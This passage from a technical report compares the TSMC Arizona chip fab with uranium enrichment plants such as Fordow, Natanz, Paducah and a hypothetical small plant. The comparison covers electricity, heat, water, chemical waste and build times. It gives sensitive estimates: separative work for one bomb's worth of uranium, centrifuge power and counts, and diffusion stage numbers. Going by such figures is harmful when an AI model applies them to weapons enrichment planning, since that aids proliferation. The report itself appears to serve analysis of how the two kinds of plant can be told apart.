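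Efficiency also improves as engineers learn to run a process. TSMC's 3-nanometre process produced 50% more per kWh in its second year of volume production than in its first. The 5-nanometre process has reached 1.8 times its first-year efficiency, although it fell back to its first-year level in one intervening year.

### Where a fab's electricity goes

TSMC reports 2,141 energy-saving measures in eight categories for 2025, but not the share of electricity that each type of equipment uses. The table therefore gives a rough breakdown of the 119 megawatts, based on physical estimates.

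| Use | Average load (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 2–8 | TSMC's projected savings; five to seven scanners at just over 1 MW |
| Vacuum pumps | 6–20 | 3,000 to 5,000 pumps at 2 to 4 kW |
| Chillers | 10–17 | 60 to 100 MW of heat to remove, with 1 unit of electricity moving 6 of heat |
| Fans | 7–14 | Cleanroom ceiling, fresh air and exhaust |
| Other tools, scrubbers, water treatment, compressed air and the rest | 60–95 | Remainder |

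EUV scanners use a lot of power because they turn very little of it into useful light. A laser vaporises droplets of tin to make the ultraviolet light, and the mirrors that guide the light to the wafer absorb most of it. Engineers usually estimate that one scanner draws a little over a megawatt. A 5-nanometre process uses EUV for about 14 layers, and a scanner can expose perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 wafers a day, so a fab the size of the one in Arizona would need five to seven scanners.

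TSMC's published projections imply a smaller load. One of its programmes cuts a scanner's power by 44% when the scanner has no wafers to expose, but cuts its annual energy use by only 8%, because a busy fab rarely leaves its scanners idle. TSMC expects the programme to save 190 GWh in total by 2030. If that is 8% of what its scanners use over about five years, they average 54 megawatts across the whole company, or less than 2% of its electricity. The projection may understate the saving, or the saving may apply to only part of the machine. In either case, scanners use a small share of a fab's electricity.

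TSMC has also reduced the power consumption of its EUV machines by 24%, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*.

Most of the load is spread over many smaller machines. Etching and deposition tools work under vacuum, so pumps in the subfab run almost constantly. The pumps send exhaust gases to scrubbers, which destroy toxic or heat-trapping compounds. TSMC keeps its electrically heated scrubbers at 700 to 1,000 degrees Celsius, and until recently it also kept the backup units that hot in case the main ones failed. Letting 2,444 backup units cool down when not needed saved 85 GWh in 2025, an average of about 4 kilowatts per unit.

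The cleanroom's ceiling fans use 2 to 5 megawatts, by the previous section's estimate. Other fans bring in 900 to 1,800 cubic metres of outside air a second and expel about as much. If these fans are 60% efficient and work against a pressure of 1,500 pascals in each direction, they use another 4.5 to 9 megawatts.

### What centrifuges use

A spinning rotor stores little energy. Each kilogram of rotor wall moving at 500 metres a second holds 125 kilojoules, which a 200-watt motor could supply in about ten minutes. Once the rotor is at speed, the motor only has to make up for gas drag and for losses in the bearings and its own windings. The rotor spins in a near vacuum to keep the drag small.

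Habib assumes 200 watts for a P-2 centrifuge, so 1,000 of them draw 200 kilowatts. Each produces 5 SWU a year, and the energy per unit of separative work is

0.2 kW × 8,760 h / 5 SWU ≈ 350 kWh per SWU

This figure is high. Habib's own notes cite a 1978 article by Donald Olander for a figure of about 100 kWh per SWU, and modern commercial machines need roughly 50, mainly because they enrich more uranium with about the same power. A Urenco TC-12 produces 40 SWU a year, so at 50 kWh per SWU it would draw about 230 watts, only slightly more than a P-2, which has an eighth of the output.

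Running Habib's plant for a year, long enough to make uranium for one bomb, takes about 1.75 GWh. The Arizona fab would use that much in 15 hours.

Fordow's power demand has to be estimated from its number of machines. Its 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges are slower than P-2s and might draw 100 to 200 watts each, or 300 to 600 kilowatts in all. Frequency converters, ventilation, lighting and the heaters that turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas could as much as double that, so the whole plant would need between 0.3 and 1.2 megawatts. A round figure of 1 megawatt is toward the high end of that range.

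Fordow used little electricity because it did little enrichment, but its centrifuges were inefficient. At Iran Watch's estimate of 0.8 SWU a year per machine, an IR-1 drawing 200 watts would use about 2,200 kWh per SWU, more than 40 times what a modern commercial machine needs and nearly as much as gaseous diffusion.

### Gaseous diffusion

Most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion before centrifuges replaced it. A compressor pushes uranium hexafluoride against a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they hit the barrier more often and a few more of them get through. About half the gas passes to the far side, where the pressure is much lower. Another compressor has to raise the pressure again before the next stage, and the plant repeats this thousands of times.

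The energy cost follows from how little each stage achieves. If half the gas passes through the barrier, the separative work of a stage is approximately

δU = G(α − 1)² / 4

where G is the mass of uranium passing through the barrier and α is the separation factor. At the 1.004 that diffusion can reach, a plant has to push 250,000 kilograms of uranium through its barriers for every SWU. Because the small difference from 1 enters as a square, a centrifuge with a factor of 1.3 needs to process only about 50 kilograms.

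Compressing gas takes energy. At a constant temperature T, the minimum for each mole is

w = RT ln r

where r is the ratio of the pressures. Suppose the compressors raise the pressure fourfold at about 75 degrees Celsius. Each kilogram of uranium then takes 17 kilojoules, and 250,000 kilograms take about 1,200 kWh. Real compressors and motors lose energy, and friction in the pipes adds to the work. If these losses double the total, the result is 2,400 kWh per SWU, the usual figure for the later American plants. Habib gives 2,500.

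The United States had three large diffusion plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. After upgrades in the 1970s and early 1980s, they could together deliver about 27 million SWU a year. At 2,400 kWh per SWU, that would take an average of 7,400 megawatts. Paducah had a capacity of about 11 million SWU a year and drew some 3,000 megawatts at full power. Utilities built two coal-fired power stations in the area largely to supply it.

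The next table compares these loads with the Arizona fab's. The centrifuge rows are based on 200 watts per machine for P-2s and the machines planned at Natanz, and on 50 kWh per SWU for modern machines.

| Plant | Average power (MW) | Compared with one Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|
| Habib's plant, 1,000 centrifuges | 0.2 | 1/600 |
| Fordow | about 1 | 1/120 |
| Natanz as planned, 50,000 centrifuges | 10 | 1/12 |
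| Modern centrifuge plant with Paducah's capacity | 65 | about half |
| First Arizona fab | 119 | 1 |
| Six fabs of the same kind | 710 | 6 |
| Paducah at full power | 3,000 | 25 |

One fab uses about 120 times as much power as Fordow and about a twenty-fifth as much as Paducah, so it is proportionally closer to Paducah. A campus of six fabs would need about a quarter of the power Paducah did. A fab and a diffusion plant such as Paducah both need high-voltage lines, large substations and cooling towers, while Fordow could have run on the kind of supply that serves a medium-sized factory.

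An enrichment plant's electricity use depends more on its method than on its scale. A modern centrifuge plant with Paducah's capacity could fuel about 100 large reactors but would use about half as much electricity as one fab.

### Why diffusion plants were so large

Even with gaseous diffusion, enriching enough uranium for one bomb would take only about 11.4 GWh, based on Habib's figure of 4,750 SWU. The Arizona fab uses that much electricity in four days. Spread over a year, it averages 1.3 megawatts, not much more than the estimate for Fordow.

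Nobody built a diffusion plant that small, partly because governments wanted far more than one bomb a year. The American plants first enriched uranium for a rapidly growing arsenal and later for reactors at home and abroad. Paducah's 11 million SWU a year is more than 2,000 times what Habib's plant delivers.

The method itself also favours large plants. Raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,250-fold, at a factor of 1.004 per stage, takes at least

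n = ln 1,250 / ln 1.004 ≈ 1,790 stages

The earlier centrifuge example, with a factor of 1.23 per stage, needed about 35 stages. Each diffusion stage has its own compressor, barrier and cooler, and every joint has to be airtight. Dividing 1.3 megawatts among 1,790 stages gives an average of about 700 watts per stage, roughly the power of a vacuum cleaner motor. Compressors that small waste more of their power, and the builder would still have to make nearly 1,800 that could survive a corrosive gas for years. Making each stage bigger costs much less than adding stages, so a country that built a diffusion plant had good reason to build a large one.

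A diffusion plant also has to circulate a lot of uranium gas for little separation, so it holds a large stock of gas and can take months to reach its final enrichment. A centrifuge cascade holds very little gas and is much quicker to bring into use.

### How the heat leaves a fab

Almost all the electricity that enters either kind of plant leaves as heat. A finished chip stores no useful energy from its manufacture. Separating mixed isotopes requires some work, but the thermodynamic minimum is tiny, about a third of a kilowatt-hour at room temperature for the 25 kilograms of uranium in the earlier example. Habib's plant uses over five million times as much, and the excess becomes heat.

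A fab also burns gas, typically to heat water and air and to destroy fumes. NIST expects each Arizona fab to use 14,160 therms a day, equal to 17 megawatts of heat. Together, the gas and electricity leave the site with about 136 megawatts of heat to get rid of.

Water carries most of the heat out of the building. One circuit runs cooling water through the tools and pumps, and another runs chilled water through coils that cool the cleanroom air. Chillers transfer the heat from the chilled water to a third circuit, which runs to the cooling towers. There the warm water trickles down through a stream of air and part of it evaporates, taking the heat with it.

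The amount that evaporates can be estimated from NIST's figures for water. The first fab is to take in 4.755 million gallons a day and discharge 3.8 million. The missing 0.955 million gallons, or 3,600 cubic metres, average about 42 kilograms a second. If all of it evaporates, the heat it removes is

Q = 42 kg/s × 2.43 MJ/kg ≈ 100 MW

That is nearly three-quarters of the total. The towers also warm the air that blows through them, and the wastewater carries away another 7 megawatts if it leaves 10 degrees warmer than the incoming supply. Some of the missing water must leave by other routes, such as damp exhaust air and wet sludge, so 100 megawatts is an upper estimate for evaporation.

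Exhaust stacks remove the rest of the heat, in amounts that vary with the weather. The fab expels about as much air as it takes in, at close to cleanroom temperature. When the outside air is 10 degrees cooler, an exhaust flow of 900 to 1,800 cubic metres a second removes 11 to 22 megawatts. On a hot Phoenix afternoon it removes nothing, because the exhaust is cooler than the air around it. The chillers must then cool the incoming air, and cooling that much air by 20 degrees adds 20 to 40 megawatts to the heat the towers must release.

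### How it leaves a centrifuge plant

Habib's 200 kilowatts need nothing so elaborate. Air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per cubic metre for each degree that it warms, so if the ventilation lets the air warm by 10 degrees, the flow has to be

200 kW / (1.2 × 10) ≈ 17 m³/s

A few large wall fans can move that much air. For steadier temperatures, an operator could run cooling water past the machines and put a chiller on the roof, no bigger than one for an ordinary office building.

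If Fordow used the estimated 1 megawatt, it would have needed about 83 cubic metres of air a second to carry away the heat with the same 10-degree rise. This is a substantial flow for a tunnel, but less than a tenth of the fresh air the Arizona fab draws in. In a tunnel with a cross-section of 30 square metres, the air would move at under 3 metres a second, the speed of a light breeze.

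## Water, wastewater and chemical waste

About a fifth of the first Arizona fab's water evaporates, mostly in the cooling towers. The rest becomes wastewater containing acids, ammonia and metals from wafer processing. A small centrifuge plant needs little or no water, and a year of its main waste fits in one steel cylinder.

### How a fab makes ultrapure water

Tap water contains salts, organic matter, gases, bacteria and fine particles, any of which can leave a defect on a wafer. Ultrapure water has almost none of them. Engineers check its purity by measuring how strongly it resists an electric current, because dissolved salts carry current. The target is 18.2 megohm-centimetres, over ten thousand times the resistivity of typical tap water. The resistivity can hardly go higher, because a few water molecules always split into ions.

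A typical plant purifies the water in six steps:

1. Filters of sand and carbon take out grit and chlorine. A softener replaces calcium and magnesium with sodium, so that scale does not clog the later equipment.
2. Pumps force the water through reverse-osmosis membranes, which hold back about 99% of the salts. The salts stay behind in a stream of reject water.
3. A vacuum draws out dissolved oxygen and carbon dioxide.
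4. Ultraviolet lamps break organic molecules into carbon dioxide and charged fragments.
5. Resin beads swap the remaining ions for hydrogen and hydroxide, which combine into water.
6. A very fine filter catches the last particles, and pumps send the water round a loop past the tools. Whatever the tools do not take goes back for another cleaning, because standing water dissolves material from the pipes and lets bacteria grow.

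The softening step matters more in Phoenix than in Taiwan. inBusiness PHX's *TSMC Breaks Ground on ‘Near-Zero’ Discharge Water Plant to Back Fabs* reports that the local water contains more calcium and magnesium, which TSMC has had to allow for in its designs.

Most of the loss occurs at the membranes. If they pass 75% of the water and the other steps together lose 7%, each litre of ultrapure water takes

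1 / (0.75 × 0.93) ≈ 1.4 litres

of city water. Engineers usually allow 1.4 to 1.6. The reject water is saltier than tap water but otherwise fairly clean, so a fab can use it elsewhere. At Intel's site in Chandler, NIST describes a separate plant that can treat 2.8 million gallons (10,600 cubic metres) of reject water a day to drinking-water quality. Intel then sends it to the cooling towers or back to the start of the ultrapure system.

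### Why a wafer needs so much

A fab cleans its wafers after most etching and polishing steps, and then has to rinse off the cleaning chemical too. In a well-stirred tank with fresh water flowing in and used water overflowing, the concentration of the chemical falls as

C = C₀ exp(−Q/V)

where Q is the water that has flowed through and V is the volume of the tank. Reducing the concentration a million-fold takes ln 1,000,000, or about 14 tankfuls. If a 50-litre tank holds 50 wafers, that is 14 litres per wafer for one rinse. Many newer tools spray wafers one at a time instead, which stops dirt from passing between them but uses more water.

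*Recycling Every Drop* (Suastegui, 2025) cites an industry estimate of 2,200 to 3,000 gallons (8,300 to 11,400 litres) of ultrapure water per 300-millimetre wafer. That volume would fill a column as wide as the wafer and 120 to 160 metres high. If a wafer goes through about 200 rinses, each uses 40 to 60 litres.

At 20,000 wafers a month, the fab would need 1.4 to 2.0 million gallons of ultrapure water a day, made from 2.0 to 3.2 million gallons of city water. These figures could be too low for Arizona, because the estimate is not specific to leading-edge wafers, which are rinsed more times than most.

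### What counts as water use

Press reports give very different figures for the same fab's water use, partly because the term can mean several things. Total use is all the water the fab's systems need, fresh or recycled. Fresh intake is the water the city delivers. Discharge is the water that goes back to the city's sewer, and evaporation accounts for most of the difference between the two. Ultrapure water is only the part of total use that the fab purifies for its wafers.

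A journalist could reasonably report the water use of Intel's three newest fabs in Chandler as 14, 8.1 or 6.1 million gallons a day, depending on whether the figure covers all water used, only water from outside the site, or only drinking water. NIST puts the total at 14 million gallons. The city supplies 6.1 million gallons of that as drinking water and about 2 million as treated sewage, and Intel recycles the other 5.9 million on site. Of the 8.1 million gallons the fabs take in from outside, they discharge 6.3 million and lose about 1.8 million, mainly to evaporation.

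Recycling rates cause similar confusion. TSMC reports a 65% rate for its first Arizona fab. *TSMC Building Water Reclamation Plant to Reduce Draw On Municipal Supply* (Hupka, 2025) notes that the company's rates leave out evaporation, which the company puts at 15 to 20% of daily use, so the 65% is best read as a share of the wastewater. Even a fab that recycled all its wastewater would need fresh water to replace what evaporates.

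### A balance for the first Arizona fab

NIST's figures for the first fab at full production, already used to estimate its cooling, are a demand of 4.75 million gallons (18,000 cubic metres) a day and a discharge of 3.8 million. The difference is 20% of the demand, at the top of the company's range for evaporation. If the fab recycles a share r of its wastewater W, and E is evaporation, its intake is

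I = E + (1 − r)W

The table shows the formula's results for E = 0.95 and W = 3.8, in millions of gallons a day. In every row, total use is 4.75, evaporation is 0.95 and ultrapure water is roughly 1.4 to 2.0.

| Wastewater recycled | City intake | Recycled water | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 0 | 3.80 |
| 65% | 2.28 | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| 85% | 1.52 | 3.23 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 1.14 | 3.61 | 0.19 |

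Recycling 95% of the wastewater cuts the intake by only 76%, because recycling does not reduce evaporation. Raising the recycling rate from 65% to 95% halves the intake and cuts the discharge to a seventh.

Published forecasts roughly agree with the formula. Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* reports that the city will eventually have to supply about 4.2 million gallons a day to three fabs. NIST's figures for the three fabs give 4.15 million at 95% recycling. AZBEX's *TSMC building water reclamation plant* forecasts that the first fab's demand will fall below 1.2 million gallons at 90% recycling, whereas the formula gives 1.33 million at 90% and drops below 1.2 million only near 95%.

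The amount the city delivers now is less clear. NIST labels the 4.75 million gallons "city water demand", which suggests that the fab buys all of it from the city even with today's recycling. Phoenix has also agreed to supply up to 11.4 million gallons a day, slightly more than the 10.45 million that NIST expects the first two fabs to demand. But according to Axios, the company said that 65% of the 4.75 million gallons the fab uses is recycled water.

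Comparing TSMC's fab with Intel's helps decide between the two readings. If TSMC discharged 3.8 million gallons a day after recycling 65% of its wastewater, it would have to produce 3.8 / 0.35 ≈ 10.9 million gallons of wastewater a day. Adding evaporation brings total use to 11.8 million gallons a day, over twice the 4.4 to 5 million that NIST lists for each of the Intel fabs, including recycled water. The 4.75 million is therefore more likely the TSMC fab's total use, which the city must be able to supply whenever the recycling equipment stops.

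On that reading, the city would deliver about 2.3 million gallons on a normal day at full production, with an upper limit of 4.75 million. The fab was still increasing production in 2025, so it probably used less than 2.3 million gallons a day that year.

### The reclamation plant

TSMC broke ground in August 2025 on the reclamation plant meant to raise the recycling rate. The site's wastewater permit requires the plant to be running by June 2028. According to Axios, it will serve the first two fabs and should start in 2028 at a rate of 85%, with a later target of 90% or more. NIST expects 95% in most of its assessment, but only "at least 90 percent" in one place.

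The current Water Resource Center cleans wastewater well enough for air scrubbers and cooling towers but not for rinsing wafers. AZ Big Media's *Managing Arizona’s most precious resource* (2026) reports that the water recycling rate was still 65% in March 2026. Scrubbers and towers can use only a limited amount of water, so raising the rate much further requires making wastewater ultrapure again. To do this, the new plant will use bacteria to break down organic matter and nitrogen compounds, then remove the remaining contaminants with softeners, filters, ion exchange and reverse osmosis.

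TSMC could not finish designing its water recycling plant until the fab was running. Suastegui, the project's manager, says the engineers needed representative wastewater to know what they had to treat. A company that wanted a very high recycling rate from the first day would have to copy the recycling plant of a nearly identical fab, and even then the local water could differ.

NIST says TSMC's Arizona plant will be based on one already operating at Fab 18 in Taiwan. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan also take treated wastewater from elsewhere. TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power* describes a plant in the Southern Taiwan Science Park that was due to reach 36,000 cubic metres a day in 2026. TSMC reports that this plant and two municipal plants together supply over 67,000 cubic metres a day, which reduced city water use at its Tainan fabs by 31%.

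Those supplies replace city water but do not prove that a single site can recycle 90% of its own wastewater. NIST reports that Intel's large treatment plant in Chandler reclaimed 688 million gallons in 2023, or only 39% of the water that entered it.

High recycling rates require additional land and electricity. The Arizona water recycling plant will cover 15 acres (6 hectares), slightly more than the area of one fab's cleanroom. Its pumps and evaporators might add 2 or 3 megawatts per fab to the electricity load, judging by what such equipment normally uses.

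The salts also have to go somewhere. Phoenix water typically contains around 600 milligrams of dissolved solids per litre. If none of these build up in the system, the city's salts reach a concentration in the discharge of

c_D = c_I × I / D

where c_I is the concentration in the intake, and I and D are the intake and discharge. Without recycling, the discharge would contain 750 milligrams per litre. At 95% it would contain 3,600, and the fab's own chemicals would be up to 20 times as concentrated, because the same amount would leave in a twentieth of the water.

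TSMC plans to include brine concentrators, which evaporate water from the leftover brine and return it as clean condensate. At 95% recycling, the city water alone would bring in about 2.6 tonnes of salts a day. Drying the brine completely would leave at least that much solid waste for lorries to take away.

### Where the chemical waste comes from

The fab uses different chemicals to clean, etch, pattern and polish a wafer. Mixing the wastes would make them harder to treat and could be dangerous, so separate drains carry them to separate systems. The table combines NIST's list of equipment for Arizona with the usual sources of each waste. The row on metals describes Intel's practice in Chandler.

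| Waste | Main source | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphuric acid | Removing resist and cleaning wafers | Purified for reuse on site or sent elsewhere for reuse |
| Other acids | Cleaning and etching | Neutralised with a base |
| Fluoride | Etching with hydrofluoric acid; washing exhaust gases | Turned into a solid sludge |
| Ammonia | Cleaning solutions and deposition gases | Separate ammonia system |
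| TMAH, a toxic base | Developing the resist | Separate TMAH system |
| Solvents | Drying wafers and handling resist | Collected in tanks; isopropyl alcohol recycled |
| Copper and cobalt | Electroplating | Metals removed before neutralisation |
| PFAS | Resists, etching and cleaning | Kept in closed tanks and treated off site |
| Fluorinated gases | Etching and cleaning tool chambers | Destroyed by heat, burning, plasma or catalysts |

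Polishing tools also produce a slurry of fine abrasive grains with traces of the metal they grind away. At the Water Resource Center, thickeners settle suspended solids out of the wastewater, and other machines squeeze water from the sludge.

Tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH), a chemical in developer, can require its own treatment system even in small amounts. If the fab develops 80 layers on each wafer, with 50 to 100 millilitres of developer per layer, and processes 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month, it would use 3 to 7 cubic metres of developer a day. The usual developer is 2.4% TMAH, so this daily volume contains 60 to 160 kilograms of the chemical. TMAH can be fatal through skin contact and contains nitrogen, which wastewater permits commonly limit, so operators cannot just neutralise it with acid and send it to the sewer.

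### Gases that become sludge

NIST puts direct greenhouse gas emissions from the three Phoenix fabs at about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 530,000 tonnes each. Most of this must come from fluorinated gases, because burning natural gas would account for less than 30,000 tonnes per fab.

TSMC's carbon footprint for a 5-nanometre wafer implies a much lower figure. Manufacturing emissions from sources other than electricity come to

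1,702 × 0.84 × 0.16 ≈ 229 kg

per wafer, or 55,000 to 69,000 tonnes a year for the fab. This is 10 to 13% of NIST's figure. NIST also expects treatment to destroy at least 90% of the fluorinated gases, so its 1.6 million tonnes may describe emissions before treatment.

The weight of gas is fairly small. A typical fluorinated gas warms the climate about 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent is about 50 tonnes of gas. If treatment destroys 90% of it, about 5 tonnes escape.

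The fluorine in the other 45 tonnes does not disappear. It mostly becomes hydrogen fluoride, which wet scrubbers dissolve and send to the fluoride treatment system. There, plants usually add calcium:

Ca²⁺ + 2F⁻ → CaF₂

Each kilogram of fluoride makes about 2 kilograms of calcium fluoride, or 4 kilograms of sludge if the sludge is half water. The 45 tonnes of gas contain perhaps 36 tonnes of fluorine, which would make nearly 150 tonnes of wet sludge a year. Hydrofluoric acid from etching adds more.

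Air permits allow the first two fabs together to release up to 90 US tons (82 tonnes) a year of organic vapours, mainly from solvents. The limit for all hazardous air pollutants combined, including hydrofluoric and hydrochloric acid, is 22.5 US tons (20 tonnes). The fab burns solvent vapours in thermal oxidisers and washes acid fumes out of the exhaust with water, which adds to its wastewater.

### Solid waste and lorries

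The Arizona site counts as a large generator of hazardous waste, but US law applies that label to any site that produces more than a tonne of it a month. Intel's site gives a better idea of scale. NIST reports that it produced 35,042 US tons (31,800 tonnes) of non-hazardous solid waste in 2023 and recycled 86% of it. That averages about 8,000 tonnes a year, or 22 tonnes a day, for each of the four fabs operating there. Intel was building two more fabs at the time, so some of this was probably construction waste. TSMC recycles 96% of its waste worldwide and sends less than 1% to landfill.

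NIST estimated that 25 lorries a day would deliver to the TSMC site in 2024, 50 in 2027 and 75 in 2029, as TSMC brings more fabs into use. The lorries carry manufacturing tools and other supplies as well as chemicals, and the fab's most hazardous materials travel by road. Even if each of the 25 lorries in 2024 carried 20 tonnes, they would bring 500 tonnes a day, while one fab without recycling would discharge 14,400 tonnes of wastewater.

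Hazardous waste may stay on site for no longer than 90 days, so lorries have to collect it regularly even when the fab produces little. The fab stores it in tanks surrounded by barriers that can hold the contents of the largest tank if it leaks. Double-walled pipes with leak detectors carry liquid waste to the tanks across an enclosed bridge.

### Cooling water and tails at an enrichment plant

Uranium hexafluoride never touches water in normal operation, and a centrifuge plant needs no ultrapure water. It may not need cooling water either, since fans can carry away the 200 kilowatts of heat from Habib's plant. If a cooling tower removed all the heat by evaporation instead, it would use

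0.2 MW / 2.43 MJ/kg ≈ 0.08 kg/s

or 7 cubic metres a day. The Arizona fab needs 2,500 times as much water without recycling and would still take in 600 times as much from the city at 95%. A tower also has to drain some water to keep salts from building up, but this would not change the comparison much. Staff need water for toilets and washing, as in any small factory.

The main waste is the tails, about 8 tonnes of hexafluoride a year in the earlier 25-kilogram example. A standard large cylinder is about 3.8 metres long and 1.2 metres across and holds about 12.5 tonnes, so a year's tails would fill less than two-thirds of it. The year's feed weighs nearly the same and would also fit in one cylinder. Two lorry loads a year could carry both, compared with 25 a day for the fab.

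Commercial-scale enrichment can leave a large amount of depleted uranium, called tails, as waste. The table assumes that cooling towers remove all the heat by evaporation. The first two plants make 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium. Fordow's output is Iran Watch's estimate of 2,400 SWU a year. The other two plants make 4.4% enriched reactor fuel and leave tails containing 0.32% uranium-235.

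| Plant | Cooling water (m³ a day) | Tails as hexafluoride (tonnes a year) | Large cylinders filled a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habib's plant | 7 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Fordow | 36 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Fuel for one large reactor, P-2 centrifuges | 160 | 260 | 21 |
| Modern centrifuge plant with Paducah's capacity | 2,300 | 26,000 | 2,100 |

The largest plant in the table would evaporate nearly two-thirds as much water as the Arizona fab. It would also fill almost six cylinders a day with tails, which operators commonly store outdoors for years. A plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fill fewer than seven cylinders in a decade and could keep them indoors.

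Little uranium hexafluoride gas escapes from a centrifuge plant's pipes because they run below atmospheric pressure, so leaks draw air in. Moisture in that air reacts with the gas to form a solid uranium compound and hydrogen fluoride inside the equipment. This can damage a cascade, so the operator has a strong reason to find and seal leaks quickly. Gas can leak outwards if workers heat a cylinder enough to raise its internal pressure above atmospheric pressure.

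Maintenance also produces some waste, including broken centrifuges, used pump oil, contaminated gloves and water from washing parts. The amounts depend on how often machines fail.

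## How long each plant takes to build

TSMC took about three and a half years to build its first Arizona fab and start volume production. Iran took between four and ten years to build Fordow and start enriching there, depending on which disputed start date is used. Building time is therefore much less useful for telling the two kinds of plant apart than floor area, electricity use or water use. They differ more in the outdoor work, which at a fab occupies thousands of people for a year or more.

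### The stages of building a fab

SEMI, a chip industry trade association, divides fab construction into three phases. Builders first put up and enclose the building, called the core and shell. They then install the mechanical, electrical and piping systems, and finally the tools. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, work on the shell starts with piles, foundations and buried pipes, then moves on to concrete and the steel frame.

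The durations in the table come from *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, a page by the software vendor iFactory, and are only indicative. iFactory allows 12 to 18 months for the whole shell phase, and its division into four steps is an estimate.

| Stage | Months | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Earthworks | 2–3 | Outdoors |
| Foundations and buried pipes | 3–5 | Outdoors |
| Concrete and steel frame | 4–6 | Outdoors |
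| Walls, roof and main utilities | 3–4 | Outdoors, then indoors |
| Cleanroom fit-out | 6–12 | Indoors |
| Tool installation and qualification | 6–12 | Indoors |

The stages would take 24 to 42 months if done one after another. Builders can save time by overlapping them, for example by fitting out one end of the building before enclosing the other.

During fit-out, workers install the fans, filters, ducts and pipes. They can assemble much of the pipework on racks in an outside workshop and bring in the finished racks, which the construction firm JE Dunn's *Closing the Loop* describes as typical. The tools move in only once the cleanroom's temperature, pressure and humidity are stable, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*.

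Connecting the tools is a big job. A large fab may have 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, or 100,000 in all, according to figures in Semiconductor Digest from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. Engineers then qualify the production line by running test wafers and adjusting the tools until enough of the chips work. Qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year after installation, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

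### The Arizona fabs

TSMC began building the first fab in April 2021 and celebrated the arrival of the first tools in December 2022, 20 months later. Volume production started in late 2024, 42 to 44 months after construction began.

The outdoor stages and most of the fit-out took less than half of the total time. The remaining work went more slowly than usual. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment. It recovered some of the lost time, but still needed about two years from the first tools to volume production. By April 2024 it had bought or installed enough equipment for an estimated 50 to 70% of the fab's planned capacity, according to NIST.

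A fab's schedule can have little to do with construction, as the second fab shows. TSMC started building it in February 2022, planning to begin production in 2026, and later delayed production to 2028. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that the company had brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. TSMC confirmed the new date in April (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), published in December, gives the same date.

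| Arizona fab | Construction began | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second | February 2022 | Last quarter of 2026 (planned) | Second half of 2027 (planned) |
| Third | About April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By the end of the decade (planned) |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | – | – |
| Fifth | December 2026 | – | No date announced |

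The second fab will have taken about 56 months to reach the stage that the first reached in 20, though both follow the same design. TSMC finished the building in 2025 and scheduled the tools to arrive about a year later. Some of that year went on indoor preparation, but the company was clearly not building as fast as it could.

Cost is one reason a company might wait. According to Exyte, the building accounts for 4 to 6 billion dollars of the more than 20 billion spent on the whole fab, so most of the spending comes with the tools. Semiconductor Engineering notes that shells can stand empty when the chip market is weak. NIST assumed that without a federal grant, TSMC would stop work on the second fab once it had a weathertight shell, and counted the fab at that stage as only 20% complete.

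TSMC had broken ground on its third Arizona fab by around the end of April 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). NIST had expected construction to begin in 2026. Chen puts the arrival of the fab's tools in September 2027, which would be about 29 months after construction began.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a much longer figure of five to seven years in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but that covers developing a new manufacturing process, building the fab and raising its output.

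### Workers, permits and site works

According to TSMC, more than 10,000 construction workers had helped build the Arizona site by December 2022. That figure and the 20,000 construction jobs that NIST expects from the first three fabs are both running totals, not the number of workers on site on any one day.

The number on site can be estimated from the total amount of work. Exyte puts it at 30 to 40 million hours for a large fab. Intel gives 6,000 construction workers for a typical fab, and if each works 2,000 hours a year, the job takes

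30 to 40 million / (6,000 × 2,000) ≈ 2.5 to 3.3 years

This build time fits the lower end of Intel's range of three to five years. TSMC was building two fabs at once in Arizona from February 2022, so the number of workers there likely peaked at 10,000 or more.

TSMC's site needed more than 600 permits, covering site development, the structure, the mechanical and electrical systems, hazardous materials and environmental protection. NIST found in May 2024, three years after construction began, that TSMC had obtained most of them. Many were phased permits, which allow builders to start on one part of a project while the authorities are still reviewing another, so the number of permits is a poor measure of how long they delayed the fab. TSMC announced the project in May 2020, the city rezoned the land that October, and construction began six months later.

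Much of the early work was outside the fab. TSMC's agreement with Phoenix led to three new main roads, and the city laid water and sewer lines and built a pumping station. APS moved the power line that crossed the site. TSMC built a concrete drainage channel to carry stormwater around the fabs. The channel covers 53 acres (21 hectares), about 70 times the area of Fordow's centrifuge floor, and is over 300 feet (90 metres) across at its widest point. The company also dug up the site's saguaro cacti to replant later.

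Outdoor work continued after the first building was enclosed. In May 2024, with production only months away, builders were still working on the specialty gas system and the Hazardous Waste Building.

### Building times by country

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) compared about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or just over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. This excludes the time for permits before construction.

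Exyte's more recent figures, in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, separate pre-construction time from construction time. The table combines the two sets of figures.

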